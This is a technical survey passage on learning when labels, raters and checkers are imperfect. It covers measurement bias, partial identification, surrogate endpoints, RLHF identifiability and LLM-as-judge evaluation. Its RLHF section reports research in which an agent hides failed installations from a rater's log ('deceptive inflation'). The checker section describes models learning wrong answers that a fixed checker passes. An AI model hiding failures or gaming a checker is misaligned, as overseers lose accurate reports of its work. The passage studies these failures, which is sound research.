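More reports help only if few of the places they come from are corrupt. If a supervisor misjudges the shower in the same way wherever the robot asks, the reports will agree but all be wrong. Everitt and colleagues therefore apply the assumption that few places are corrupt mainly to faulty sensors, whose errors depend on where the agent is, and suggest analysing irrational or mistaken supervisors under different assumptions.

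## How the causes of labelling errors limit what can be inferred

Asking about the shower from several rooms helps the robot when a sensor is faulty but not when the supervisor is mistaken. The false reports may look the same in both cases, so to choose the right remedy, a learner has to know or assume what causes the errors.

A causal graph is a way to write such assumptions down. Each quantity is a point, and an arrow from one point to another means that the first directly influences the second. The missing arrows are the stronger claims, because each of them rules out an influence. Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Ground(less) Truth*, draw one for predictive models that support human decisions. It contains the unobserved target, the recorded proxy, the features the model sees, the information only the human sees, and the decision itself. Three simpler graphs cover most of what follows:

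- **Errors depend only on the target.** The patient's description x and the disease Y are connected, and an arrow runs from Y to the record S. Nothing else points to S, so one supervision channel applies to everybody.
- **Errors also depend on a feature.** Another arrow runs to S from something the learner uses for prediction, such as the patient's age group.
- **Only selected cases have labels.** Somebody decides which patients to examine, and the others have no record. The decision may depend on x and also on things that the file leaves out, such as how ill the patient looked.

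### Two groups with the same disease rate

Suppose 30% of patients in each of two groups, A and B, have a disease. Raters never give a false alarm, but they miss 10% of cases in group A and 40% in group B. The recorded rates are then 27% and 18%. Perfect raters would record the same rates if 27% of group A and 18% of group B had the disease. If nothing limits the miss rate, the true rate in group B could be anything from 18% to 100%.

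If errors depended only on the target and there were no false alarms, both groups would have the same miss rate, so the ratio of their recorded rates would equal the ratio of their true rates. A learner that wrongly assumes errors depend only on the target therefore concludes that the disease is 1.5 times as common in group A, and more data only makes it more confident in that conclusion.

This can produce an error floor. Suppose an untreated illness has a loss of 3 and a needless treatment a loss of 1, so treatment is worthwhile when the risk of illness is above 25%. If the learner sees only each patient's group, it should treat group A under both explanations, but it should treat group B only if the true rate is 30%, not if it is 18%. The wrong choice for group B adds 0.20 to the expected loss per patient in the first case and 0.28 in the second. By the two-target argument, even a learner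 that treats some of group B at random has an expected loss at least 0.12 per patient above that of the best choice under one of the explanations. Relative signal strength would measure the damage to yes-or-no predictions, but computing it requires the true rates.

If we assume that raters miss cases at the same rate in each group, the difference in disease is real. If we instead assume equal disease rates, the raters must be treating the groups differently. The reason for choosing either assumption has to come from outside the records.

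Several measurements would also separate the two explanations:

- An expert could recheck patients in group B whose records say "well". If raters miss 40% of cases, about 15% of these patients are ill, and 30 rechecks find at least one missed case with a probability of 99%. If the raters are perfect, the expert finds none.
- A second rater could examine everybody. With independent misses, both raters would record "ill" for 10.8% of group B, compared with 18% if raters are perfect. Two readings are enough here, instead of the usual three, because there are no false alarms. But if both raters overlook the same mild cases, they will always agree and look perfect.
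- A blood marker could help if its errors are the same in both groups. If the marker is informative and equally common in both groups, the disease rates must be equal, even if nobody knows how accurate the marker is.

*Proxy-Guided Measurement Calibration* (2026) develops the idea behind the blood marker. It separates the factors behind a biased record into those that reflect the true outcome and those that produce the bias. It then uses proxies that respond only to the first kind to estimate what the record would have been without the bias. The method depends on the assumption that the bias does not affect the proxies. If laboratories read the marker less carefully for group B, the original problem would return.

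### Restoring a causal effect

Errors in a feature can also hide what a treatment does. Suppose that half of all patients are severely ill, and that doctors treat 80% of the severe cases but only 20% of the mild ones. Treatment raises the chance of recovery from 30% to 40% in severe cases and from 80% to 90% in mild ones. Yet only 50% of treated patients recover, compared with 70% of untreated ones, because most treated patients were severely ill. Severity is a confounder, which means it affects both treatment and outcome.

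The standard correction compares patients of the same severity z and then averages over the population:

P(recovery | do(treatment)) = Σ_z P(recovery | treatment, z)·P(z),

where do(treatment) means that everybody gets the treatment regardless of severity. This gives the right answer, an improvement of 10 percentage points. But if the files misstate severity for 20% of patients at random, adjusting for recorded severity still makes the treatment look harmful, with an effect of −12 points.

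Pearl (2012), in *On Measurement Bias in Causal Inference*, explains how to remove this bias when the error rates are known, a procedure he calls effect restoration:

1. For each combination of treatment and outcome, find the shares of patients recorded as severe and as mild. In the example, 14.6% of all patients received treatment, recovered and have a "severe" record, and 10.4% received treatment, recovered and have a "mild" record.
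2. Apply the inverse of the error matrix. The share of patients who received treatment, recovered and were truly severe is (0.8 × 14.6% − 0.2 × 10.4%)/0.6 = 16%.
3. Put the reconstructed shares into the adjustment formula.

As with the corrected losses for flipped labels, the inverse recovers only averages, and it exists unless the two error rates add up to 1. Severity must also be the only confounder, and its recording errors must not depend on the treatment or the outcome. If the errors do depend on either, the analyst needs a separate matrix for each combination of treatment and outcome. Even when these conditions hold, the estimate varies more from sample to sample than it would with correct records.

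| Method | Estimated effect on recovery, unlimited data |
|---|---|
| Compare treated with untreated patients | −20 points |
| Adjust for recorded severity | −12 points |
| Effect restoration, assuming 10% errors | −6 points |
| Effect restoration, assuming 20% errors (correct) | +10 points |
| Effect restoration, assuming 25% errors | Impossible |

An analyst who assumes a 10% error rate gets the wrong sign, with no contradiction to reveal the mistake. Assuming 25% gives a negative number of mild patients who received treatment and failed to recover, so that rate must be wrong. Pearl notes that such contradictions can expose a wrong error matrix, but a wrong matrix doesn't always produce one, as the 10% row shows.

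### Two proxies instead of a known error matrix

Under certain conditions, a second record of severity can replace knowledge of the error rates. Kuroki and Pearl (2014), in *Measurement bias and effect restoration in causal inference*, derive conditions for restoring effects from proxies of a confounder, with or without an external study of the errors. With finitely many severity levels, the reasoning resembles the three-annotator result: among patients with the same treatment, the two records and the outcome act as three readings of severity. They identify the error matrix, up to the names of the levels, if

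- the three readings are independent once severity and treatment are fixed,
- each record's error matrix has an inverse, and
- the chance of recovery differs between severity levels.

To combine the treated and untreated patients, the errors of at least one record must also be the same for both.

The error matrix isn't always necessary. *Identifying Causal Effects With Proxy Variables of an Unmeasured Confounder* (2016) gives a weaker condition, and also covers a causal graph for which Kuroki and Pearl had to assume that the variables were jointly normal. In the example, suppose a doctor and a nurse each record severity, and each is independently wrong 20% of the time.

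| Treatment | Nurse's record | Doctor's record says "severe" | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated | "Severe" | 76.5% | 42.9% |
| Treated | "Mild" | 50% | 65% |
| Untreated | "Severe" | 50% | 55% |
| Untreated | "Mild" | 23.5% | 77.1% |

In the whole population, the doctor records 50% of patients as severe. The two middle rows also have 50%, so both have the population's true mix of severity, and their recovery rates differ by the correct 10 points. The analyst finds this difference without using the 20% error rate. If no row had matched, the analyst could have drawn a straight line through each treatment's two points and read off the recovery rate at 50%, because the recorded share of severe cases and the recovery rate both change linearly with the true share.

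For this comparison, the doctor's record must depend only on severity, and the nurse's record must have no link to recovery except through severity and treatment. The rate at which the doctor records "severe" must also vary with the nurse's record. If the doctor copies the nurse's entry for 10% of patients, the estimated effect falls from 10 points to 3.5.

*Relative Bias Under Imperfect Identification in Observational Causal Inference* (2025) derives the bias of such two-proxy estimates. One part of the bias comes from a proxy that is invalid on the treatment side and another from a proxy that is invalid on the outcome side, and both depend on how strong the proxies are. Unmeasured confounding amplifies the outcome-side part, so an invalid proxy can cause the most bias when confounding is strong, which is when analysts most need the method.

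### Intervals instead of single answers

When assumptions don't determine one answer, they may still rule out most of the possible ones. The economist Charles Manski developed partial identification, which gives the full range of values that fit both the data and the assumptions. Horowitz and Manski applied it in 1995 to data in which a limited share of records may be wrong, and Molinari applied it in 2008 using restrictions on the error matrix.

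Suppose 30% of records are labelled positive and at most 10% of all records are wrong. If the full 10% are false positives, the true rate is 20%, and if they are all false negatives, it is 40%. Every rate in between is also possible. In general, for a recorded rate q and a cap λ on the share of wrong records, the true rate lies between q − λ and q + λ, cut off at 0 and 1. More records of the same kind give a more precise q but don't narrow the interval.

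Further assumptions narrow it by different amounts:

| Assumption | Range of the true rate |
|---|---|
| At most 10% of records are wrong | 20% to 40% |
| The same, with no false positives | 30% to 40% |
| The same, with equal flip rates for both classes | 25% to 30% |
| The same two error rates at every clinic | 25.5% to 40% |
| The same, with equal flip rates for both classes | 27.3% to 30% |

The last two rows follow from *Partial Identifiability in Discrete Data With Measurement Error* (2020) and use differences between clinics instead of the 10% cap. Suppose that the share of positive records is 75% at one clinic, 6% at another and in between elsewhere, and that annotators are right more often than wrong. They must then recognise at least 75% of true cases, since otherwise no clinic could reach that share, so the upper limit is 0.30/0.75, or 40%. They also can't wrongly label more than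 6% of healthy patients as positive, so the lower limit is (0.30 − 0.06)/(1 − 0.06), or 25.5%. This reasoning fails if annotators work differently at different clinics, as the raters did with groups A and B.

Economists use similar limits on how much people misreport. *Misclassification in Difference-in-differences Models* (2022) studies a method that compares changes over time in treated and untreated groups. A cap on misclassification gives bounds on the treatment's effect, which narrow to a single value when the cap is zero. *Partial Identification of Binary Choice Models with Misreported Outcomes* (2024) lets the misreporting rate differ between people, and a lower cap again gives tighter bounds.

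As with unknown flip rates, the harm depends on the learner's task. If a rate is known only to lie between 20% and 40%, a learner that has to report it may be wrong by 10 points even with its best answer, 30%. But if the learner only has to decide whether to treat, and treatment is worthwhile above a risk of 15%, the uncertainty causes no unavoidable error, because treatment is worthwhile at every rate in that range.

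### Labels that exist only for selected cases

Missing labels can leave the true rate unknown even when every recorded label is correct. Suppose a loan officer approves 60% of applicants and 20% of these borrowers default, so that 12% of all applicants are approved and then default. The other 40% never got a loan, so the default rate if everyone had received one could be anywhere from 12% to 52%. The width of this interval, 40 percentage points, equals the share of applicants whose labels are missing. The same calculation applies to applicants with a given description x, using the rates for that x.

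The usual way to get a single answer is to assume that labels are missing at random given x. This means that rejected applicants would have defaulted as often as approved ones with the same x. The lender must also approve some applicants at every x. The missing-at-random assumption fails if the officer turned down riskier applicants because of something in the interview that isn't in the file. A model trained on approved loans will then underestimate the risk of the rejected applicants.

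*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) examines whether an algorithm could improve on a human decision-maker, such as a judge, when only selected cases have labels. If the judge sees more than the recorded features, the paper gives partial identification results for particular loss functions. It gets single answers, with methods for statistical inference, only by assuming that labels are missing at random given the features and that every case's probability of selection is bounded away from zero and one.

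Having several decision-makers can narrow the range. Suppose that applicants are randomly assigned to either the officer above or a second officer, who approves 90% of her applicants, of whom 10% default. From her records alone, the overall default rate could be anywhere from 9% to 19%. Because assignment is random, both officers face the same rate on average, so that rate must lie in both intervals, between 12% and 19%. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) proves that bounds of this kind are tight, meaning that every value inside them is consistent with the data and the assumptions. The argument is valid only if assignment is random given x and the officer has no influence on whether a borrower repays.

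The lender could also approve a random sample of the applicants it would otherwise reject. As in the inspection game with revealing acceptance, it would accept some losses to get the missing labels.

### When a better proxy means a worse outcome

Medical trials often measure a surrogate endpoint, such as heart rhythm, because the outcome that matters, such as survival, takes years to observe. Chen, Geng and Jia (2007), in *Criteria for surrogate end points*, showed that a treatment can make the true outcome worse even when it improves the surrogate and improving the surrogate improves the true outcome on average. They call this the surrogate paradox.

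Suppose that a drug influences survival only by giving patients a regular heart rhythm.

| | Group 1 (40% of patients) | Group 2 (60%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of the drug on the share with a regular rhythm | +100 points | 0 | +40 points |
| Effect of a regular rhythm on survival | −10 points | +30 points | +14 points |
| Effect of the drug on survival | −10 points | 0 | −4 points |

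A drug might make the heartbeat regular only in patients whom a regular rhythm harms. A learner trained on heart rhythms would recommend the drug, and even perfectly accurate records of millions of rhythms wouldn't reveal the mistake. Something similar happened with drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats but increased mortality.

The paradox persists under several earlier definitions of a good surrogate, including the strict requirement that the treatment affect the true outcome only through the surrogate. The example meets this requirement. Further assuming that a regular rhythm never harms anyone and that the drug never makes a rhythm irregular would rule out the paradox here, but this is hard to check because nobody can observe the same patient with and without a regular rhythm. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) proposes conditions that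 can be tested because they involve only observed data. According to earlier work described in *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (2017), even a surrogate that predicts the right direction for the average can still fail for the distribution of outcomes.

### Errors that change with the treatment

A treatment can also change how accurate the proxy is. An audit of an algorithm that used medical costs as a proxy for medical need to select patients for a care program assumed that enrolment had no effect on costs or health. *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (Guerdan, Coston and colleagues, 2023) reanalysed the error rates separately for enrolled and unenrolled patients. Among unenrolled patients, costs wrongly indicated need in 37% of those without it and missed 39% of those with it. Among enrolled patients, the figures were 64% and 13%, which is consistent with closer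 medical supervision raising costs.

Suppose that 30% of patients have a medical need whether or not they enrol, so the program has no effect. With these error rates, costs would indicate need for 71% of enrolled patients and 44% of the others. A learner that ignored the difference in error rates between the two groups would estimate that the program makes people sicker.

Guerdan and colleagues correct for both problems together. For each treatment, they correct the loss using that treatment's error rates. They also give more weight to patients who were unlikely to receive the treatment they got, so that each treatment group resembles the whole population. The method assumes that error rates don't vary with x once treatment and target are fixed, that no unrecorded factor influences both the treatment and the outcome, and that every kind of patient has some chance of receiving each treatment.

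They first tested the method on simulated data, where the true outcomes are known. The table shows accuracy in predicting outcomes without treatment, after training on 60,000 examples. Outcomes under treatment had no recording errors.

| Training method | No false positives, 40% missed | 20% errors in each class | 40% false positives, none missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores treatment and errors | 54.2% | 54.9% | 46.8% |
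| Uses true outcomes but ignores treatment | 61.6% | 60.5% | 60.5% |
| Separates treatments but ignores errors | 51.4% | 75.1% | 61.9% |
| Both corrections, estimated error rates | 69.1% | 66.6% | 64.6% |
| Both corrections, known error rates | 73.7% | 72.5% | 75.0% |
| Uses true outcomes without treatment | 77.1% | 77.0% | 76.9% |

The three methods in the top rows stopped improving by about 50,000 examples. Their remaining errors come from the methods, since other corrections performed better on the same kind of data. In the middle column, however, ignoring the labelling errors worked better than correcting them, because equal flip rates leave the best yes-or-no prediction unchanged. Having to estimate the error rates lowered performance by 5 to 10 points, even though the simulation exactly satisfied the assumptions behind the estimates.

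Those assumptions are the anchor points described earlier: patients with no risk (a minimum anchor) and patients certain to have the outcome (a maximum anchor). Guerdan and colleagues add a third type, a known average rate for the population, which might come from a separate study of undiagnosed heart attacks. Any two of the three identify both error rates for a treatment.

They then took data from two real experiments, a lottery for public health insurance in Oregon and a job-training program, flipped some of the untreated people's outcomes at known rates, and measured the error in the estimated average treatment effect. With known error rates, the corrected method did about as well as one trained on the true outcomes. With estimated rates, combining a minimum anchor with the average rate worked well, but both combinations that used a maximum anchor did poorly. In the Oregon data, the highest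 estimated risk was about 85% for untreated people and 81% for treated ones, so nobody was certain to have the outcome. Even if the records were perfect, a method that used the maximum anchor would estimate that 15% of cases among the untreated had gone unrecorded.

Methods that ignore treatment always estimate an effect near zero. They looked accurate in Oregon only because the true effect there was 1.5 points, and they did poorly on the job-training data, where it was −7.7 points. Guerdan and colleagues could find the false anchor because they had the true outcomes. In ordinary use nobody has those outcomes, and no one can detect a false anchor from the records alone.

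## Limits on learning from human comparisons, weaker supervisors and automatic checkers

Developers of language models rarely know the true quality of an answer, so they train models on a rater's choice between two answers, labels from a weaker model, or the output of a program that checks the answer. What a learner can infer from such feedback depends on assumptions about its errors.

### What comparisons reveal

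In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare pairs of behaviours, a learner infers a reward function from their choices, and further training looks for the behaviour with the highest inferred reward. The usual model of the choices is the Bradley–Terry model, from 1952. If G(a) is the value of behaviour a to the rater, the probability of choosing a over b is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(G(a) − G(b)))),

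where β > 0 measures how consistent the rater is. With β = 1, the rater picks the better behaviour 73% of the time if the values differ by 1, and 95% of the time if they differ by 3.

Since ln(P/(1 − P)) = β(G(a) − G(b)), unlimited comparisons determine every difference in value if β is known. They can't determine a constant added to all values, but such a constant never changes which behaviour is best. If β is unknown, the scale is also undetermined, because a rater with β = 2 and values of 0 and 1 has the same choice probabilities as one with β = 1 and values of 0 and 2. The scale matters only when somebody has to weigh the values against something else, such as money or another rater's values.

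In this model, the rater's errors help the learner. Suppose three outcomes have values of 0, 1 and 10. A rater who never errs would rank them in the same order if the values were 0, 9 and 10. The learner must choose between the middle outcome and a coin toss between the other two. The coin toss is better by 4 in the first case and worse by 4 in the second, so by the two-target argument every learner loses at least 2 in one of them. This lower bound doesn't apply with a Bradley–Terry rater, who confuses outcomes more often when their values are close, because the error rates then show how far apart the values are. This doesn't contradict the rule that added noise can't help, since nobody could produce such errors from the error-free ranking alone. But the learner has to know the exact form of the errors and may need very many comparisons. With β = 1, a rater errs only once in about 22,000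 choices between values of 0 and 10.

### Changes to a reward that the data cannot detect

A reward function usually scores single steps, each from a state s through an action to a next state s′. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which changes to these scores leave each kind of data exactly the same. Two kinds of change are especially important:

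- Potential shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward of each step. Φ is any function of the state (zero where an episode ends), and γ is the discount factor, by which rewards lose value with each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, and Φ equal to 10 in the kitchen and 0 elsewhere, a robot gets 9 for entering the kitchen, loses 1 for every step it stays there and loses 10 for leaving. However long it stays, the discounted total is zero.
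- Redistribution moves reward between the possible results of an action without changing the action's average reward.

| Unlimited data of this kind | Changes to the reward that it can't detect |
|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry comparisons of parts of episodes | Rewards for impossible steps |
| Bradley–Terry comparisons of whole episodes | Potential shaping with the same Φ at every starting state; rewards for steps that no episode reaches |
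| Error-free comparisons of parts of episodes | Multiplication by a positive number and rewards for impossible steps; in some environments, any change that keeps the order of the step rewards and leaves zeros at zero |
| Demonstrations by someone who errs less often when errors lose more | Potential shaping, redistribution, and rewards for steps that no episode reaches |
| Demonstrations by a perfect expert | Any change that leaves the same actions best in every state the expert visits |

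An undetectable change is harmless if every reward that fits the data leads to the same decision. Skalse and colleagues find that this holds for most sources when the decision is which policy is best in the environment the data came from. The main exception is error-free comparisons, for the reason the coin toss illustrates.

The same ambiguity can do harm in a new environment. Suppose a delivery robot's shortcut ends at the front or back door equally often, and the main road is worth 0.4. Demonstrations show that the shortcut is worth 0.5 on average, but not whether the front door is worth 1 and the back door 0, or the reverse. If the shortcut later always ends at the front door, it is worth either 1 or 0. A learner that doesn't know which can minimize its worst-case average loss by taking the shortcut 60% of the time. It then loses an average of 0.24 compared with always taking the better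 route, whichever route that is. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if an action's results have changed, then for any average reward one chooses, some reward function fits the old data and gives the action that average.

Comparisons would prevent this failure because the rater sees which door the robot reached. But they give no information about steps that were impossible during training. Combining sources reduces the ambiguity if each detects changes that the other misses.

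### When nobody knows how a person errs

All these results assume that the learner knows how choices follow from values. Armstrong and Mindermann, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), consider a person whose degree of rationality is unknown. Someone who always picks the option she values most behaves exactly like someone with the opposite values who always picks the option she values least. This difficulty resembles the mirrored rewards in the no-free-lunch theorem of Everitt and colleagues. Preferring the simpler explanation doesn't help much, because the person with the opposite values takes hardly more words to describe.

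One objection is that very modest assumptions rule out such explanations. The mirrored account implies that people want to burn their hands but keep failing to. A single preference that everyone is sure of is enough to reject it, just as knowing that e₀ + e₁ is below 1 was enough to tell which class was "ill" and which was "healthy". If raters also choose the better of any two options more than half the time, unlimited comparisons give the right ranking, even if nobody knows the error rates.

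This reply works for haphazard mistakes but not for systematic ones. Suppose a rater picks the longer of two answers 70% of the time. She may value length, or she may want short answers and mistake length for care. In the second case she is wrong about these pairs more often than right, so the assumption fails, but we can't tell that from her choices. To call them mistakes, we need other evidence, such as what she picks after checking both answers thoroughly. Modest assumptions therefore help less when more of people's mistakes are systematic.

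### Raters who see only part of what happened

Even a perfectly consistent rater can mislead a learner if the rater cannot see all of the behaviour. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies a rater who sees only a log of what a software agent did. The rater forms a belief about the events behind the log and chooses according to the Bradley–Terry model, using the average value under that belief.

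In the main example, an agent has installed a graphics driver, worth 1, and can then install a second package. Success adds 10 and failure subtracts 5. The agent can also suppress error messages so that a failed attempt leaves no trace in the log. A hidden failure subtracts 6, because the user dislikes not being told.

Suppose the installation works half the time. When the log shows nothing after the driver, the rater thinks the agent is equally likely to have stopped there (worth 1) or hidden a failure (worth −5), so the rater values the log at −2. A logged failure is worth −4. Hiding a failure therefore raises the rater's estimate by 2 but lowers the true value by 1.

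| After installing the driver, the agent | True value on average | Value as the rater sees it |
|---|---|---|
| stops | 1 | −2 |
| tries the package and logs any failure | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| tries the package and hides any failure | 3.0 | 4.5 |

RLHF selects the bottom row no matter how many comparisons the rater makes. It selects the middle row only if the rater, on seeing the short log, thinks a hidden failure is more than five times as likely as an early stop.

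Too much suspicion also does harm. If the installation works only 10% of the time, the agent should stop. A rater who is 90% sure that a short log hides a failure would rate stopping at −4.4, although it is worth 1. The rater would correctly rate trying the package with full logging at −2.5, so RLHF selects that instead. Lang and colleagues call this failure overjustification and the earlier one deceptive inflation. They prove that, if each state always produces the same observation, any policy that RLHF wrongly prefers to the best one must show at least one of these failures.

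Part of the problem is that ordinary RLHF treats the rater as fully informed. Suppose instead that the learner knows the rater's beliefs. Write them as a matrix B with a row for each log and a column for each course of events, so that each row lists the probabilities the rater assigns after reading that log. If G is the vector of true values, the comparisons determine B·G up to a constant. Another vector of values fits all the comparisons exactly when, apart from a constant, it differs from G by a vector that

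- B turns into zero, and
- some assignment of rewards to states could produce.

Lang and colleagues call the set of such vectors the ambiguity. If it contains only the zero vector, knowing the beliefs is enough to recover the true values up to a constant.

In the example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages. If the rater thinks the two cases are equally likely, the comparisons reveal only the average of their values. They fit the true rewards, where success adds 10 in both cases, but also rewards where success adds 5 without suppression and 15 with it. Under the second set, suppressing errors is worth 5.5 and logging them only 1. A learner could choose logging if it assumed that suppressing errors never improves an outcome, but it can't learn this from the comparisons.

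In the other example, the installer prints nothing when it succeeds, so the rater can't tell a quiet success from an early stop. This time, knowing the rater's beliefs is enough to recover both values. Logs with only one explanation determine the value of stopping, and the value of a quiet success then follows from the average of the two.

Lang and colleagues tested both kinds of learner on simulated raters, using exact choice probabilities and two settings of each example. The learner that ignored the rater's limited view chose a suboptimal policy in all four settings. The learner that knew the rater's beliefs found the best policy in three and failed in the one shown in the table. The theory also leaves ambiguity in one of those three settings, and Lang and colleagues attribute the success there to luck.

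Lang and colleagues also prove that if there is no ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values. It is harder to work out even roughly what real raters believe, since they don't assign a probability to every possible course of events. They suggest modelling what raters expect about the few features that matter to them.

### What a pass rate measures

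For mathematics and programming, developers can replace the rater with a checker, which is either a fixed program or another language model. Let p be the share of a model's answers that are right. The checker's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of right answers that it passes, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong answers that it passes. Then

observed pass rate = TPR·p + FPR·(1 − p) = FPR + (TPR − FPR)·p.

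If TPR and FPR are the same for all models and TPR exceeds FPR, the pass rate rises with true accuracy p, so ranking models by pass rate gives the right order. The pass rate can still be far from p, however. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows that it overstates accuracy when p is below FPR/(FPR + 1 − TPR) and understates it when p is above that value. For example, a lenient checker with a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 30% overstates accuracy below about 86% and understates it above. With this checker, a model that is right half the time passes 62.5% of its tests, while one that is right 95% of the time passes about 92%.

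Anyone who knows the two rates can solve the formula for p, because the channel is invertible, like the label flips earlier. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) estimates both rates from a small set of true labels and uses the formula to convert a limit on the true failure rate into a limit on the judge's reported rate. The number of true labels needed for this kind of correction depends on the checker's accuracy. If the checker judges right and wrong answers correctly with the same probability q, the corrected estimate has a smaller bias than the raw pass rate once the number of true labels is of order 2q/(2q − 1)², according to *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. Up to a constant, this is about 3 for q = 0.9, 30 for q = 0.6 and 110 for q = 0.55. The denominator is the familiar (1 − 2σ)², with σ = 1 − q.

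A checker can rank two models in the wrong order when its error rates differ between them. Suppose it passes 90% of each model's right answers. Model A is right 70% of the time, and the checker passes 10% of its wrong answers, for an overall pass rate of 66%. Model B is right only 60% of the time, but it writes its wrong answers so confidently that half of them pass, for an overall pass rate of 74%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that comparing models is more fragile than scoring one, because a correction that is accurate for one model may be wrong for another.

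Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) show in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that a judge can even reverse the ranking completely. For example, a judge might answer 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly, while the models being ranked get all of those right and some others too. A model with 85% accuracy then agrees with the judge on 95% of questions, while a model with 90% accuracy agrees on only 90%, because the judge marks each additional correct answer as a mistake. In the formula, the TPR is lower than the FPR, which is 100% because these models are wrong only where the judge makes the same error.

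Dorner and colleagues used Llama 3 70B, which scores 79% on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, to grade ten leading models on that benchmark, and the resulting ranking differed greatly from the true one. They also prove that if a judge agrees with the truth on a share r of answers, its estimate of a model's score can be off by up to 1 − r in either direction. Even at 99% agreement, two models must differ by more than 2 percentage points for their ranking to be guaranteed correct without further assumptions.

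### Training against an unreliable checker

When a developer trains a model on a checker's verdicts, right answers receive an average reward equal to the checker's true positive rate (TPR), and wrong answers receive an average reward equal to its false positive rate (FPR). If both rates are constant and the errors are independent, the policy with the most right answers also has the highest average reward, so the checker's errors don't impose a minimum error rate on the policy.

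Real checkers' errors can depend on how an answer is worded or formatted. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites work in which language-model judges passed between 35% and 66.8% of wrong answers that began with a phrase such as "Let's solve this problem step by step". Fixed programs more often make the opposite mistake and reject right answers in an unexpected format. In one dataset the paper cites, over 38% of the answers that such a program rejected were right. The share of right answers that the program rejects also depends on how many of all the answers are right. If the program never passes a wrong answer, the 38% figure means it rejects 61% of right answers when half of all answers are right, and 15% when 80% are.

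Cai and colleagues propose two corrections. The backward correction applies the earlier correction for label flips to rewards, replacing the recorded reward S (1 for a pass, 0 for a rejection) with (S − FPR)/(TPR − FPR). The forward correction gives passed answers a weight of 1 − TPR and rejected answers a weight of −TPR, so it requires only the TPR.

Training of this kind makes each answer more or less likely in proportion to its reward. The forward correction amounts to subtracting TPR from every reward. Subtracting a constant from all the rewards, or dividing them all by a constant, doesn't change the direction of the average update. With constant error rates, the uncorrected rewards therefore push the model in the right direction on average, only more weakly. The standard training method, which centres and rescales the rewards for each problem, would cancel both corrections. Cai and colleagues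 point this out and skip that step when they use the corrected weights. Skipping it also changes how much each problem counts, which may explain part of the gains in their experiments.

They trained four small language models on mathematics problems and tested them on six benchmarks. Their main checker was a fixed program. In some runs, a small language model rechecked answers that the program had rejected, which also gave an estimate of the program's true positive rate (TPR). The table shows the average percentage of problems solved on the first attempt.

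| Source of the reward | Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill 1.5B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen2.5-Math 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 20.3 | 45.2 | 12.6 | 25.2 |
| Fixed program | 31.6 | 50.8 | 15.9 | 41.1 |
| Language-model judge | 27.0 | 49.6 | 8.7 | 29.6 |
| Fixed program, with appeals | 30.1 | 51.2 | 14.1 | 39.3 |
| Fixed program, with appeals and forward correction | 33.7 | 53.2 | 17.3 | 43.1 |

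Training with the judge gave worse results than training with the fixed program for all four models, and it left Llama worse than before training. Appeals recover right answers that had been rejected, but they lowered the average for three of the four models, probably because they also accept wrong answers, which training then makes more common.

In another experiment, Cai and colleagues made the simulated checker's errors depend on the format of the answer. The checker passed 20% of wrong answers, and it rejected 5% of right answers in ordinary formats and 45% in risky ones. Uncorrected training lowered Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B's score from 20.3% to 17.6%, while training with the backward correction raised it to 31.2% and with the forward correction to 31.9%. The corrected runs used verdicts from the same checker, so the drop came from the training method, not from an error floor.

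However, a floor is possible in this setup because each verdict comes from a fixed rule applied to the answer's text. A wrong answer that passes once will pass every time, so a model that learned to produce such answers could earn full rewards without solving anything. This couldn't happen with independent random errors, because wrong answers would pass only 20% of the time in the long run.

### When a student exceeds its supervisor

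A learner can easily do better than its supervisor if the supervisor's errors are random, as the majority votes over flipped labels showed. Errors that follow a pattern are harder to remove. Interest in when learners can outperform their supervisors grew after 2023, when Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained strong language models on labels from weaker ones and found that the strong models often did better than the weak ones.

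*Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) gives a bound for predicting numbers under squared error:

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit,

where the misfit is the average squared difference between the student's predictions and the supervisor's labels. The basic version assumes that

- the true function belongs to the student's model class,
- the class is convex, which means that a weighted average of any two of its functions also belongs to it, and
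- the student finds the function in the class that is closest to the supervisor's labels, with unlimited data.

The proof is geometric. The student's function s is the point of a convex set closest to the supervisor's function w, and the true function t is also in the set, so the angle at s between the directions to w and t is at least 90 degrees. By Pythagoras, the squared distance from w to t is at least the sum of the squared distances from w to s and from s to t.

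Suppose two copies of an essay differ only in their font, and both deserve a 5. The supervisor gives them 7 and 4, so its average squared error is 2.5. The student's class contains only rules that ignore fonts, so the closest it can get to the supervisor's scores is 5.5 for both copies. The misfit is then 2.25. The student's error is 0.25, which equals the supervisor's error minus the misfit and is an error floor. If the supervisor had given both copies a 7, the student would have too, with zero misfit and no improvement.

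The student therefore gains because its class can't express the supervisor's taste in fonts, not because of its size. A student flexible enough to reproduce that taste would copy it and have the same error of 2.5. A claim that human supervision imposes an error floor on every learner therefore needs assumptions about both the supervisors' errors and what the learner already knows.

The first premise is hard to check. If fonts did matter and the true scores were 7 and 4, the supervisor would be right, and the misfit of 2.25 would be the student's own error. The labels are the same in both cases, so a large misfit is evidence of improvement only if there is already reason to trust the student's class. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* also covers the case where the class only comes close to the truth. The bound then has an extra term of order √ε, where ε measures how far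 the class is from the truth, and further terms that vanish as the sample grows.

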